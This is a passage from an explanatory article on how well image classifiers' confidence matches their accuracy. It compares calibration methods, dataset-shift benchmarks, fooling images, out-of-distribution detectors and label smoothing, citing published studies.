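They compared the plain network with several methods for improving its probabilities. They fitted temperature scaling on clean held-out images. For the deep ensemble, they trained ten networks separately from different random starting weights. Dropout switches off random units of the network, normally only in training, but they left it on at test time and averaged 128 predictions per image. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and they again averaged over 128 draws. Two variants that need less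 computation apply dropout or SVI only in the last layer. Full SVI was too difficult to get working on ImageNet.

The table gives each method's ECE on the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
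| Ten-network ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the plain network's confidence and accuracy differed by about 29 percentage points or more. The ResNet-110 that Guo and colleagues tested on clean CIFAR-10 images had an expected calibration error of 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the corruption grew more intense. Good calibration on the clean test set usually did not carry over to the corrupted sets.

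The ensemble did best overall, but on CIFAR-10 dropout had a slightly lower median, and temperature scaling did better than the ensemble at the lower quartile (0.022 against 0.031). The ensemble's advantage is in the cases with large errors. Ovadia and colleagues also measured accuracy among high-confidence answers on blurred images, which matters to anyone who accepts answers above a confidence threshold. The ensemble and dropout were more accurate on these answers than the other methods.

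ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the ensemble results imply that the plain networks were mostly overconfident on the corrupted images. The confidence of an averaged prediction can't exceed the average confidence of the member networks, and it is lower wherever they favour different classes. The ensembles were also more accurate than single networks. Lower confidence and higher accuracy would have increased the ECE of underconfident networks, but the median ECE fell by about 70% on both datasets.

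### Why one temperature isn't enough

Temperature scaling helped on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by 61%, but the upper quartile by only 38%. On ImageNet the reductions were 29% and 21%. It worked well at low intensities, but its ECE rose steeply as the corruption grew stronger. On a non-image task, predicting clicks on online adverts, Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the input categories at random and found that scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

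An invented example illustrates the problem. A network distinguishes cats from dogs, and on clean photographs the logit of its chosen class always exceeds the other by 4. With two classes and a margin of $m$, its confidence is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}$$

which is 0.98 at $T = 1$. The network is right on 88% of the clean photographs, so it is overconfident. Fitting the temperature on held-out clean photographs gives $T$ of about 2, which lowers the confidence to 0.88 and makes the network calibrated. Then fog sets in. The margins shrink a little, and the accuracy drops a lot.

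| Photographs (invented) | Margin | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 | Confidence at T = 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Light fog | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Heavy fog | 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Accuracy falls by 28 points between clean air and heavy fog, but confidence at the fitted temperature falls by only 6. In heavy fog, the network is therefore overconfident by 22 points, which is better than the 35 points without scaling but still poorly calibrated. A temperature of 7.4 would calibrate the network on the foggy photographs but make it underconfident by 25 points on the clean ones. Light fog would need a temperature of about 3.2.

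The fitted number $T$ is the same for every image, so scaled confidence can drop in fog only as far as the logits shrink. Fitting chooses $T$ so that the sum of the true classes' logits equals the sum implied by the network's probabilities. In fog, the true class has the highest logit less often, which lowers the first sum. The second sum depends only on the network's outputs and falls much less. The two sums no longer match, but nobody can detect the mismatch without labels for the foggy photographs.

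The conflict between clean and shifted images also occurs with real data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared recalibration methods and training losses on eight tasks, from animal photographs to chest X-rays. On five of the eight, lower calibration error on the shifted images tended to come with higher calibration error on the clean ones.

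### A wider network did not match the ensemble

A ten-network ensemble has ten times as many weights as a single network, so its good calibration might have come from its size. To check, Ovadia and colleagues trained plain and dropout networks with twice as many filters per layer on CIFAR-10. At medium and high intensities of corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals.

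Doubling the filters gives most layers twice as many inputs and outputs, which roughly quadruples the weights, so the widened network is still much smaller than a ten-network ensemble. However, Ovadia and colleagues also found that five networks were enough for most of the ensemble's gain, and a five-network ensemble is not much bigger than the widened network. Size therefore seems unlikely to explain the gain. Guo and colleagues also found that extra width made calibration worse on clean images, which is further evidence against that explanation.

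The ranking of methods was less stable than the table suggests. Ovadia and colleagues ran a smaller test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which they rotated or slid sideways by increasing amounts. SVI was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but the best by a wide margin on strongly shifted ones. It had the lowest confidence, and its high-confidence answers were the most accurate. On CIFAR-10 it fell behind both the ensemble and dropout. New methods are often tested first on MNIST because it is small and quick to run, but this result is a good reason to distrust rankings obtained on it.

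### Images with no right answer

Ovadia and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers and the digit networks on Not-MNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. For both tests, they plotted the entropy and confidence of the predictions.

Most methods classified the letters as digits with high confidence and low entropy. SVI again gave the least confident predictions. On the house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy. The ensemble's entropy was also high, while the two last-layer methods did worse than the plain network.

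Temperature scaling came first on house numbers after trailing the ensemble on corrupted images. A temperature above 1 flattens every prediction, including those for clear photographs of trucks. High entropy on unfamiliar images helps a user only if it is noticeably lower on familiar ones. The ensemble's result is more useful in this respect because it had high entropy on house numbers and high accuracy on the classes it was trained to name.

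### New photographs of the same classes

A corrupted test set is made from the original photographs, so the objects, poses and backgrounds stay the same. In newly collected photographs, any of these can change, even if the collector tries to keep them constant. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, created a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the process used to make the original ImageNet test set as closely as they could.

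Recht and colleagues downloaded candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and kept to uploads from a similar period. At least ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, viewed each grid of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency. The researchers included original test images in the grids to measure their selection frequencies, then sampled ten new images per class with a matching spread of frequencies, 10,000 in all.

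Every network did worse on the new set, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on average. A ResNet-152, for instance, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. The drop is too large to be chance, since 10,000 images determine accuracy to within about one point. It also doesn't seem to come from researchers tuning their networks too closely to the old test set, because the most recent networks would then have lost the most. They lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of the networks barely changed.

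Recht and colleagues suspect that the new images are slightly harder. When they kept only images that at least 70% of workers had picked, the average drop in accuracy shrank to 3.2 points, and when they used the most frequently picked images, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three versions of the test set contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that the drop on the matched set is below 3.6 points, so part of the measured drop may be an artefact of the matching method.

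When accuracy drops on new photographs, confidence may not drop with it, even if every photograph is of a familiar kind. Suppose that half of the images to which a network gives 0.9 confidence are easy and it gets all of them right, while the other half are harder and it gets 80% right. Its accuracy on these images is 90%, so it is calibrated. Now suppose that a new test set contains four hard images for every easy one at this confidence. Accuracy drops to 84% and the network is overconfident, although neither the network nor either kind of image has changed. If it had given the easy images 1.0 confidence and the hard ones 0.8, it would have stayed calibrated on the new test set.

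*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured expected calibration error (ECE) on ImageNetV2 for networks ranging from AlexNet to models that were new at the time. On ImageNetV2 and other naturally shifted test sets, less accurate networks tended to have larger calibration errors.

### Photographs chosen because a network got them wrong

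ImageNet-A is a much harder set of ordinary, unedited photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 ImageNet classes for which a mix-up would be a glaring error, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They downloaded many images of these classes from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and the nature site iNaturalist. They then ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each image, and discarded the image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the true class a probability above 15%. Finally, they limited how often the same confusion could appear and hand-picked clear, unambiguous images from the rest.

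Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 got past the two networks, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 made it into the final set. The complete benchmark has 7,500 images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified only 2.17% correctly, though ordinary networks get at least 90% right on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Networks often make these mistakes by relying on colour, texture or background. For example, leafy branches led to the answer "capuchin monkey", and frames of one swimming alligator were classified as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

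*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) reports that an ImageNet-trained ResNeXt-101, a relative of the ResNet, classified 10.2% of ImageNet-A correctly and had a root-mean-square calibration error of 54.5%. This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. For the same bins, the ECE must be between 30% and 54.5%. Underconfidence can account for only a small part of that error, because accuracy this low cannot exceed confidence by much.

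The network was nearly as bad at ranking its answers by confidence. Orhan also reports the network's accuracy on its most confident answers, averaged over every share of the images it might answer. This average was 12.3%, and it would have equaled the plain accuracy of 10.2% if confidence were unrelated to correctness. Handing the doubtful cases to a person would hardly have helped, since the confident cases were almost as likely to be wrong. A network of the same design that Facebook had first trained on about a billion Instagram images did far better, with an accuracy of 45.4% and a calibration error of 26.8%.

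Some of this overconfidence may come from the way the images were chosen rather than from the networks. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network classifies 1,000 images with 0.9 confidence and gets 100 of them wrong. On a benchmark that keeps only those 100, its confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is zero, so it looks severely overconfident. The two ResNet-50s used to filter ImageNet-A are in this position. Their accuracy on the remaining crops is zero by construction, so their ECE there equals their average confidence.

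The 15% rule strengthens the effect by keeping only images for which the network assigned at least 85% of the probability to wrong classes. It removes images on which the network made a reasonable mistake, such as giving the right class 0.40 and a wrong one 0.45.

The ResNeXt-101 was not used in the filtering, so its figures are less distorted, though still affected because networks trained on the same images share many of their mistakes. AlexNet and a DenseNet-121 were not used either, and both got about 2% right. ImageNet-A is good evidence that many networks can be confidently wrong about the same clear photographs, but it doesn't show how often a user will come across one.

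### Drawings, camera traps and tissue slides

ImageNet's labellers were told to avoid drawings and paintings, so networks trained on ImageNet get few examples of them. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images that show objects from 200 ImageNet classes as art, cartoons, toys, sculptures and the like. The images usually preserve the object's shape, but its texture and colours may be entirely different.

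Minderer and colleagues also measured ECE on ImageNet-R and found that calibration again tended to be worse where accuracy was lower. Because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, researchers usually discard the other 800 logits before computing the softmax. If a network gives "banjo" a probability of 0.50 and classes outside the 200 a total of 0.30, its confidence in "banjo" becomes 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. The measured confidence therefore belongs to a 200-class version of the network, and the original network might have given a different answer.

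The images in WILDS, a collection of datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), come from settings where shifts arise in practice. Roschewitz and colleagues used two of its datasets in their experiments. iWildCam contains camera-trap photographs of animals in 182 classes, and its shifted images come from other places. Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue in two classes, and its shifted images are stained differently. Roschewitz and colleagues trained six kinds of network from scratch on each of their eight tasks and measured ECE and the Brier score on shifted images.

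Their comparison of training losses hints that the standard networks were overconfident on the shifted images. Before any recalibration, a loss that discourages confident predictions in two ways gave the lowest ECE on those images in seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks with everyday photographs, its ECE was half that of standard training. Lowering confidence would not have helped on so many tasks if the standard networks had been underconfident.

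Species frequencies also differ between camera-trap sites, a difficulty that blurring images cannot reproduce. Suppose that deer are nine times as common as boar at the training sites, and that a dark photograph fits both equally well. A calibrated network answers "deer" with confidence 0.9. At a new site with as many boar as deer, that answer is right only half the time, but the logits and confidence stay the same because the photograph looks the same. This is more than a change in the input images, because the relation between images and labels has changed too. In practice the two changes often occur together, and Roschewitz and colleagues list a change in class frequencies for four of their eight tasks.

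### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

Results on artificial corruptions carry over only partly to natural shifts, and one gain in accuracy clearly failed to. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training a ResNet-50 partly on images with the textures of paintings reduced its average error on ImageNet-C, relative to AlexNet's, from 76.7% to 69.3%. The same kind of training raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by just 0.13 points. ImageNet-A is a harsh test because ResNet-50s were used to filter its images, but the result shows that resistance to noise and fog need not extend to unusual scenes.

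Whether good calibration on clean images carries over to shifted images depends on which models are compared. Minderer and colleagues compared whole families of networks and found that the networks no other network beat on both accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet images kept that position on the natural shifts. Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on clean images usually failed to carry over, but they were mostly comparing ways of correcting one architecture. A fitted temperature can bring ECE on clean images close to zero without changing how the logits respond to a shift. A different architecture may respond differently, and Minderer and colleagues found that the calibration of some newer families deteriorated more slowly as corruption increased.

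Rankings of correction methods are less dependable. Roschewitz and colleagues tested two methods designed for shifted images that together had achieved the best results on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On natural shifts, one was no better than plain temperature scaling when both had the same extra data to learn from. The other helped on some tasks, did harm on others and often made little difference. The advantage of ensembles held up better, with groups of three networks better calibrated on the shifted images than their individual members.

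The size of the calibration error measured on a benchmark doesn't transfer to other shifts. A median ECE of 0.127 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images covers 16 corruptions at five intensities, which researchers chose and weighted equally. It would have been lower if more of the corruptions had been mild. Nobody knows how often each corruption will occur with a given camera, let alone a change that isn't on the list. A hospital that wants to know how overconfident its classifier will be on images from a new scanner still needs labelled images from that scanner.

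## How confident are networks about things they never learned?

Some images belong to none of the classes a network was trained on. The network has no output for "none of these", so softmax still divides all the probability among the known classes.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which could have served as a warning. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. For cat, dog and fox, logits of −6, −8 and −9 give "cat" the same confidence of 0.84 as the earlier 4, 2 and 1, although they might come from an image that fits all three animals badly. Confidence measures how far the best class is ahead of the others, even when none of them fits well.

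One alternative to softmax is to give each class its own sigmoid output. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on plant diseases, points out that this removes the competition between classes that can inflate confidence on unfamiliar images. All the outputs can be low at once. If every logit is −6, for example, each class gets a probability of only 0.002. But if the training data contain no unfamiliar images, the loss doesn't directly require low logits on them.

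A softmax network could still have low confidence by giving every class about the same probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain that this seldom happens because softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns small differences between them into large differences in probability. If one of ten logits exceeds each of the other nine by 5, its class gets a confidence of 0.94.

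### Images evolved to fool a network

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would classify with near certainty. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly picks an image from its collection, alters it at random and keeps the result if the network gives it a higher confidence for some class than any earlier image. They ran the search on a LeNet trained on handwritten digits and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

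In one version of the experiment, the algorithm altered each pixel separately, which produced images like television static. Within 50 generations, it had evolved images for each digit that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool, with a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations. For 45 of those classes, though, the algorithm found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence.

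In the other version, a small evolving network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to create symmetrical and repeating patterns. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in these patterns was 88.11%, similar to its confidence in real photographs. People could not recognise most of the patterns, but many contained a detail of the predicted class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Removing some repeated details often lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the classifiers tend to learn such details more than the overall structure of objects.

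Averaging three ImageNet networks with different architectures did not prevent the problem. When the algorithm had to fool their average, it still reached 90% confidence or more for 231 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining networks with an added class for fooling images. This failed on digits even after 15 rounds, because the algorithm kept finding new images that got 99.99% confidence. One round on ImageNet cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made by the same pattern-generating method into the new class. It had learned to detect the style of the images, which helps against that method but not necessarily others.

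Because the algorithm searched for high confidence, these results prove that such images exist but not that a camera will often produce one.

### Noise and unfamiliar images without a search

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one network on MNIST digits and others on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then measured their confidence on random noise and on images from other datasets. Nobody had optimised these inputs to fool the networks. They also reported the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

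| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | Letters in many typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters from other alphabets | 86% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |

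An average confidence of 91% on noise is much too high as a probability, but the AUROC of 90% shows that most real digits got even higher confidence. AUROC depends only on how the images rank by confidence, so it can be high even when the confidences themselves are misleading. If nearly all familiar images get 0.99 or more and most noise gets less than 0.98, a threshold between those values separates them well.

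That threshold can't distinguish an unfamiliar image from a difficult familiar one. On CIFAR-10 test images that the network misclassified, its average confidence was 80%, higher than on the scenes. Low confidence is therefore a reason to check an answer, but it doesn't show whether the right class is one the network learned.

### Why confidence can approach one far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks some of this overconfidence is unavoidable. The family uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are

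$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ are fixed for that region. Row $v_k$ of $V$ determines how the logit of class $k$ changes with the input.

If an input $x$ is an image, multiplying it by a growing number $\alpha$ makes every pixel brighter in proportion. By the theorem, for almost every input $x$, the confidence at $\alpha x$ tends to one as $\alpha$ grows. The proof has three steps.

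1. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it can't come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, which changes in proportion to $\alpha$ apart from a constant. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Two classes can tie only if $x$ is exactly perpendicular to the difference between their rows, which almost no $x$ is.
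3. The confidence in class $k$ is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_k}}$$

Every $(v_k - v_l)\cdot x$ is positive, so each term in the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to one.

Suppose there are two classes whose logits are equal at $\alpha = 0$, and the gap between them grows by 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$. Confidence is then 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$. Temperature scaling only delays this rise. With $T = 2$, confidence reaches 0.993 at $\alpha = 20$ instead of $\alpha = 10$.

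The theorem requires that no region has two classes with identical rows in $V$, because their logits would then differ by a constant throughout the region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very mild condition for a normally trained network. The network must also be piecewise linear, which it is if it uses ReLU, convolutional and residual layers and the usual pooling. Attention layers are not piecewise linear, so the theorem doesn't cover vision transformers. It also doesn't cover Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks, which used a smooth relative of ReLU and were still 91% confident about noise.

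A more serious limit is that $\alpha$ must grow without bound, but pixel values have a maximum. With values from 0 to 1, an image that contains a pixel of 0.8 leaves the valid range once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.25. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They multiplied random noise by increasing values of $\alpha$ until a network reached 99.9% confidence, and the median $\alpha$ required was 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers.

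They then clipped the scaled noise to the valid range, and each of their four ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to over 98% of the resulting images. These images were valid but odd, because with $\alpha = 8.1$ about 88% of the pixel values end up at the maximum. The theorem proves little about photographs of unfamiliar objects, which lie well inside the range.

Softmax alone doesn't make confidence rise with distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of contributions that shrink with distance from each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$.

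### Training on noise

The remedy in the same paper is to show the network noise during training and penalise confidence on it. Each batch is half labelled images and half noise. The noise is made from random pixels or from training images with their pixels shuffled, and is then blurred. The penalty for each noise image is the logarithm of the network's confidence, which is lowest when the network assigns every class the same probability.

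This worked on ordinary noise, but small changes to a noise image could bring the confidence back up. Hein and colleagues therefore added a search. Their full method, ACET, alters each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel value to raise the confidence as far as possible, and penalises the result:

$$\text{loss} = \text{NLL} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\max_{\|u - Z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \ln p_k(u)\right]$$

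Here $Z$ is a noise image, $u$ an altered version of it and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty.

The table compares an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained with ACET. The last two columns use a common detection test, which sets the confidence threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar images and then counts how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts.

| Unfamiliar images | Average confidence, ordinary | Average confidence, ACET | Accepted, ordinary | Accepted, ACET |
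|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.11 | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 | 0.26 | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.75 | 66.7% | 67.7% |

Test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.4% with ACET, against 8.9% without it. ACET also greatly reduced confidence on house numbers, the unfamiliar images that Ovadia and colleagues used. But it made no real difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images most closely. Users are most likely to encounter overconfidence on similar images like these, so training a network to be less confident on noise solves the easier part of the problem.

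The ordinary network's results also show that AUROC can look respectable even when a network accepts most of the images it should reject. Its AUROC on house numbers was 85%, yet it accepted 78% of them.

### Plain confidence against purpose-built detectors

Researchers have since developed dozens of scores for detecting images of unseen classes with an already trained network. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. One such score, the "energy" score, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so it keeps the overall level that softmax discards. It is 4.17 for the logits 4, 2 and 1, and −5.83 for −6, −8 and −9.

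Other detectors ignore the logits and use the features $\phi(x)$ that the network computes just before them. The Mahalanobis method averages the training features of each class to get a centre $\mu_c$, and estimates one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread around all the centres. It then measures the distance from a new image to each centre,

$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

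and rejects the image if even the smallest distance is too large. Unlike softmax probabilities, these distances can all be bad at once.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the length of the feature vector often distorts this measurement. In some networks, images with short feature vectors appeared close to a class regardless of what the images showed. Müller and Hein correct for this by first rescaling every feature vector to length one. They tested the method on 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of images from classes the networks had not learned, again with thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images.

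| Score | Unseen-class images accepted, average |
|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 52.7% |
| Energy | 53.0% |
| ASH-S (prunes and rescales features) | 90.7% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

The best detector cut the share of accepted images by a third, but energy did no better than plain confidence, and ASH-S did far worse. The choice of network made a bigger difference. With plain confidence, a ResNet-50 accepted 72.0% of the unseen-class images, while EVA02-L, a large transformer with much more pretraining, accepted 27.0%. No detector brought the ResNet-50 below 49.5%. Part of EVA02-L's advantage may come from having been trained on some of the "unseen" classes, since its training data also included ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes.

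The poor result of ASH-S is surprising, because it ranks among the best detectors in another large comparison. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Plain confidence ranked low on average, but no detector was best on every network. ASH and several others did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50 recipe and worse on networks trained differently. Developers usually test new detectors on that original recipe, so a detector's published score may not hold for a different network.

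Krumpl and colleagues also separated familiar images that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. When plain confidence was used to distinguish these images from images of unseen classes, the AUROC was 90.7% for the correct ones and 67.7% for the wrong ones. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, scored 89.7% for both groups. But GRAM was no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones, at 50.0%, while plain confidence reached 84.8%. Anyone who wants a single score to decide which cases need a human check may therefore prefer confidence, because it catches some wrong answers and some images of unseen classes.

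### Unseen classes inside ImageNet itself

Some older test sets contain objects from ImageNet's own classes, and the photographs in older sets often look different from ImageNet's in ways that a detector can exploit. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, avoided both problems by looking for labelling errors in ImageNet's validation set. They started with 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Annotators checked each one using reverse image search and a language model's description, and kept 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. These include a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, labelled "weasel", and a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

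Rozumnyi and colleagues tested plain confidence and 20 other detectors on eight networks. The table shows four of them.

| Network | Accepted, plain confidence | Accepted, best detector | AUROC, plain confidence | AUROC, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 80.2% | 71.8% | 74.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 69.2% | 73.7% | 80.3% |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 65.0% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 64.4% | 75.3% | 81.0% |

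Even the best combination accepted almost two thirds of the images. The comparison also favours the detectors, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best one for each network after seeing the results. On NINCO, an earlier test set whose makers had checked it for familiar objects, EVA02-L with its best detector accepted only 16.9% of the images. The new images are hard because people once mistook them for the labelled class, so they represent easily confused cases more than the full range of images a camera might capture. Variants of Mahalanobis++ accepted the fewest images on six of the eight networks, which supports Müller and Hein's result with independent data.

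Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with written names. Users can add names for things outside the 1,000 classes, which lets the model assign probability to those names too. When the researchers added about 20 similar-looking alternatives per class, suggested by a language model, the best of eight such models accepted 51.3% of the images. It accepted 6.0% when they supplied the true names of the 522 kinds of object in the set. The model could tell a tayra from a weasel once "tayra" was an option, but in practice nobody has a complete list of the objects a model might encounter.

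## Does label smoothing make confidence reliable?

When a network trains on hard labels, it can keep lowering its loss by producing larger logits long after it has learned to classify its training images correctly. Label smoothing removes this incentive by using soft labels, which give every class a little probability. Developers adopted it to improve accuracy, and it is now so common on ImageNet that some papers use it without mentioning it, according to *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024). Label smoothing usually reduces overconfidence, but it can make networks underconfident, and it tends to make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

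### A finite gap between the logits

With $K$ classes, smoothing of strength $\alpha$ replaces the hard label $y_k$ with

$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit becomes $p_k - y_k^{\text{LS}}$, which is zero when the softmax probabilities equal the targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits, so for every wrong class $j$ the loss asks for

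$$z_y - z_j = \ln \frac{0.91}{0.01} = \ln 91 \approx 4.5$$

In general, the gap is $\ln\left(1 + K(1-\alpha)/\alpha\right)$. It grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero, which is the case of hard labels.

Training with label smoothing reduces the gap between the true class's logit and the others if it becomes too large. Suppose the true class's logit is 10 higher than each of the other nine, which gives a confidence of 0.9996. With a hard label, the gradient on the true class's logit is −0.0004, so gradient descent still raises that logit. With smoothing, the gradient is +0.09, so the logit falls.

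Label smoothing deliberately uses training targets that differ from the true class probabilities. If the predicted class is right with true probability $\pi$, the ideal output under smoothing is $(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha/K$. In the ten-class example, an answer that is certain to be right gets a confidence of 0.91, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.55. A network that learned its targets perfectly would therefore be underconfident about both. Smoothing improves calibration only to the extent that it offsets overconfidence from causes such as overfitting.

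### Lower calibration error on two datasets

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared smoothing with temperature scaling. The table gives the ECE of each network.

| Dataset | Network | Hard labels | Hard labels and temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |

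Smoothing removed 84% of the calibration error on CIFAR-100 and about half on ImageNet, where Müller and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ extensively. Temperature scaling did slightly better on both datasets and doesn't involve retraining the network. Smoothing avoids the separate recalibration step, but choosing a good $\alpha$ still requires held-out labelled images.

### Tight clusters and lost similarities

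Müller and colleagues also examined the features that the network computes just before the logits. The last layer multiplies an image's features $x$ by a weight vector $w_k$ for each class to get the logit $x \cdot w_k$. The weight vector acts as a template for the class, since

$$\|x - w_k\|^2 = x \cdot x - 2\,x \cdot w_k + w_k \cdot w_k$$

The first term is the same for every class and the last usually varies little between classes, so a larger logit means that the features are closer to that class's template. Label smoothing pushes the logits of the wrong classes to be equal, and therefore pushes the features to be equally far from those classes' templates.

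Müller and colleagues visualized the effect of smoothing by projecting the features of three classes at a time onto the plane through those classes' templates. With hard labels, the training images of each class formed a broad cluster. With smoothing, they formed tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. Validation images still spread from the corners towards the centre, so the network's confidence can vary from one image to another.

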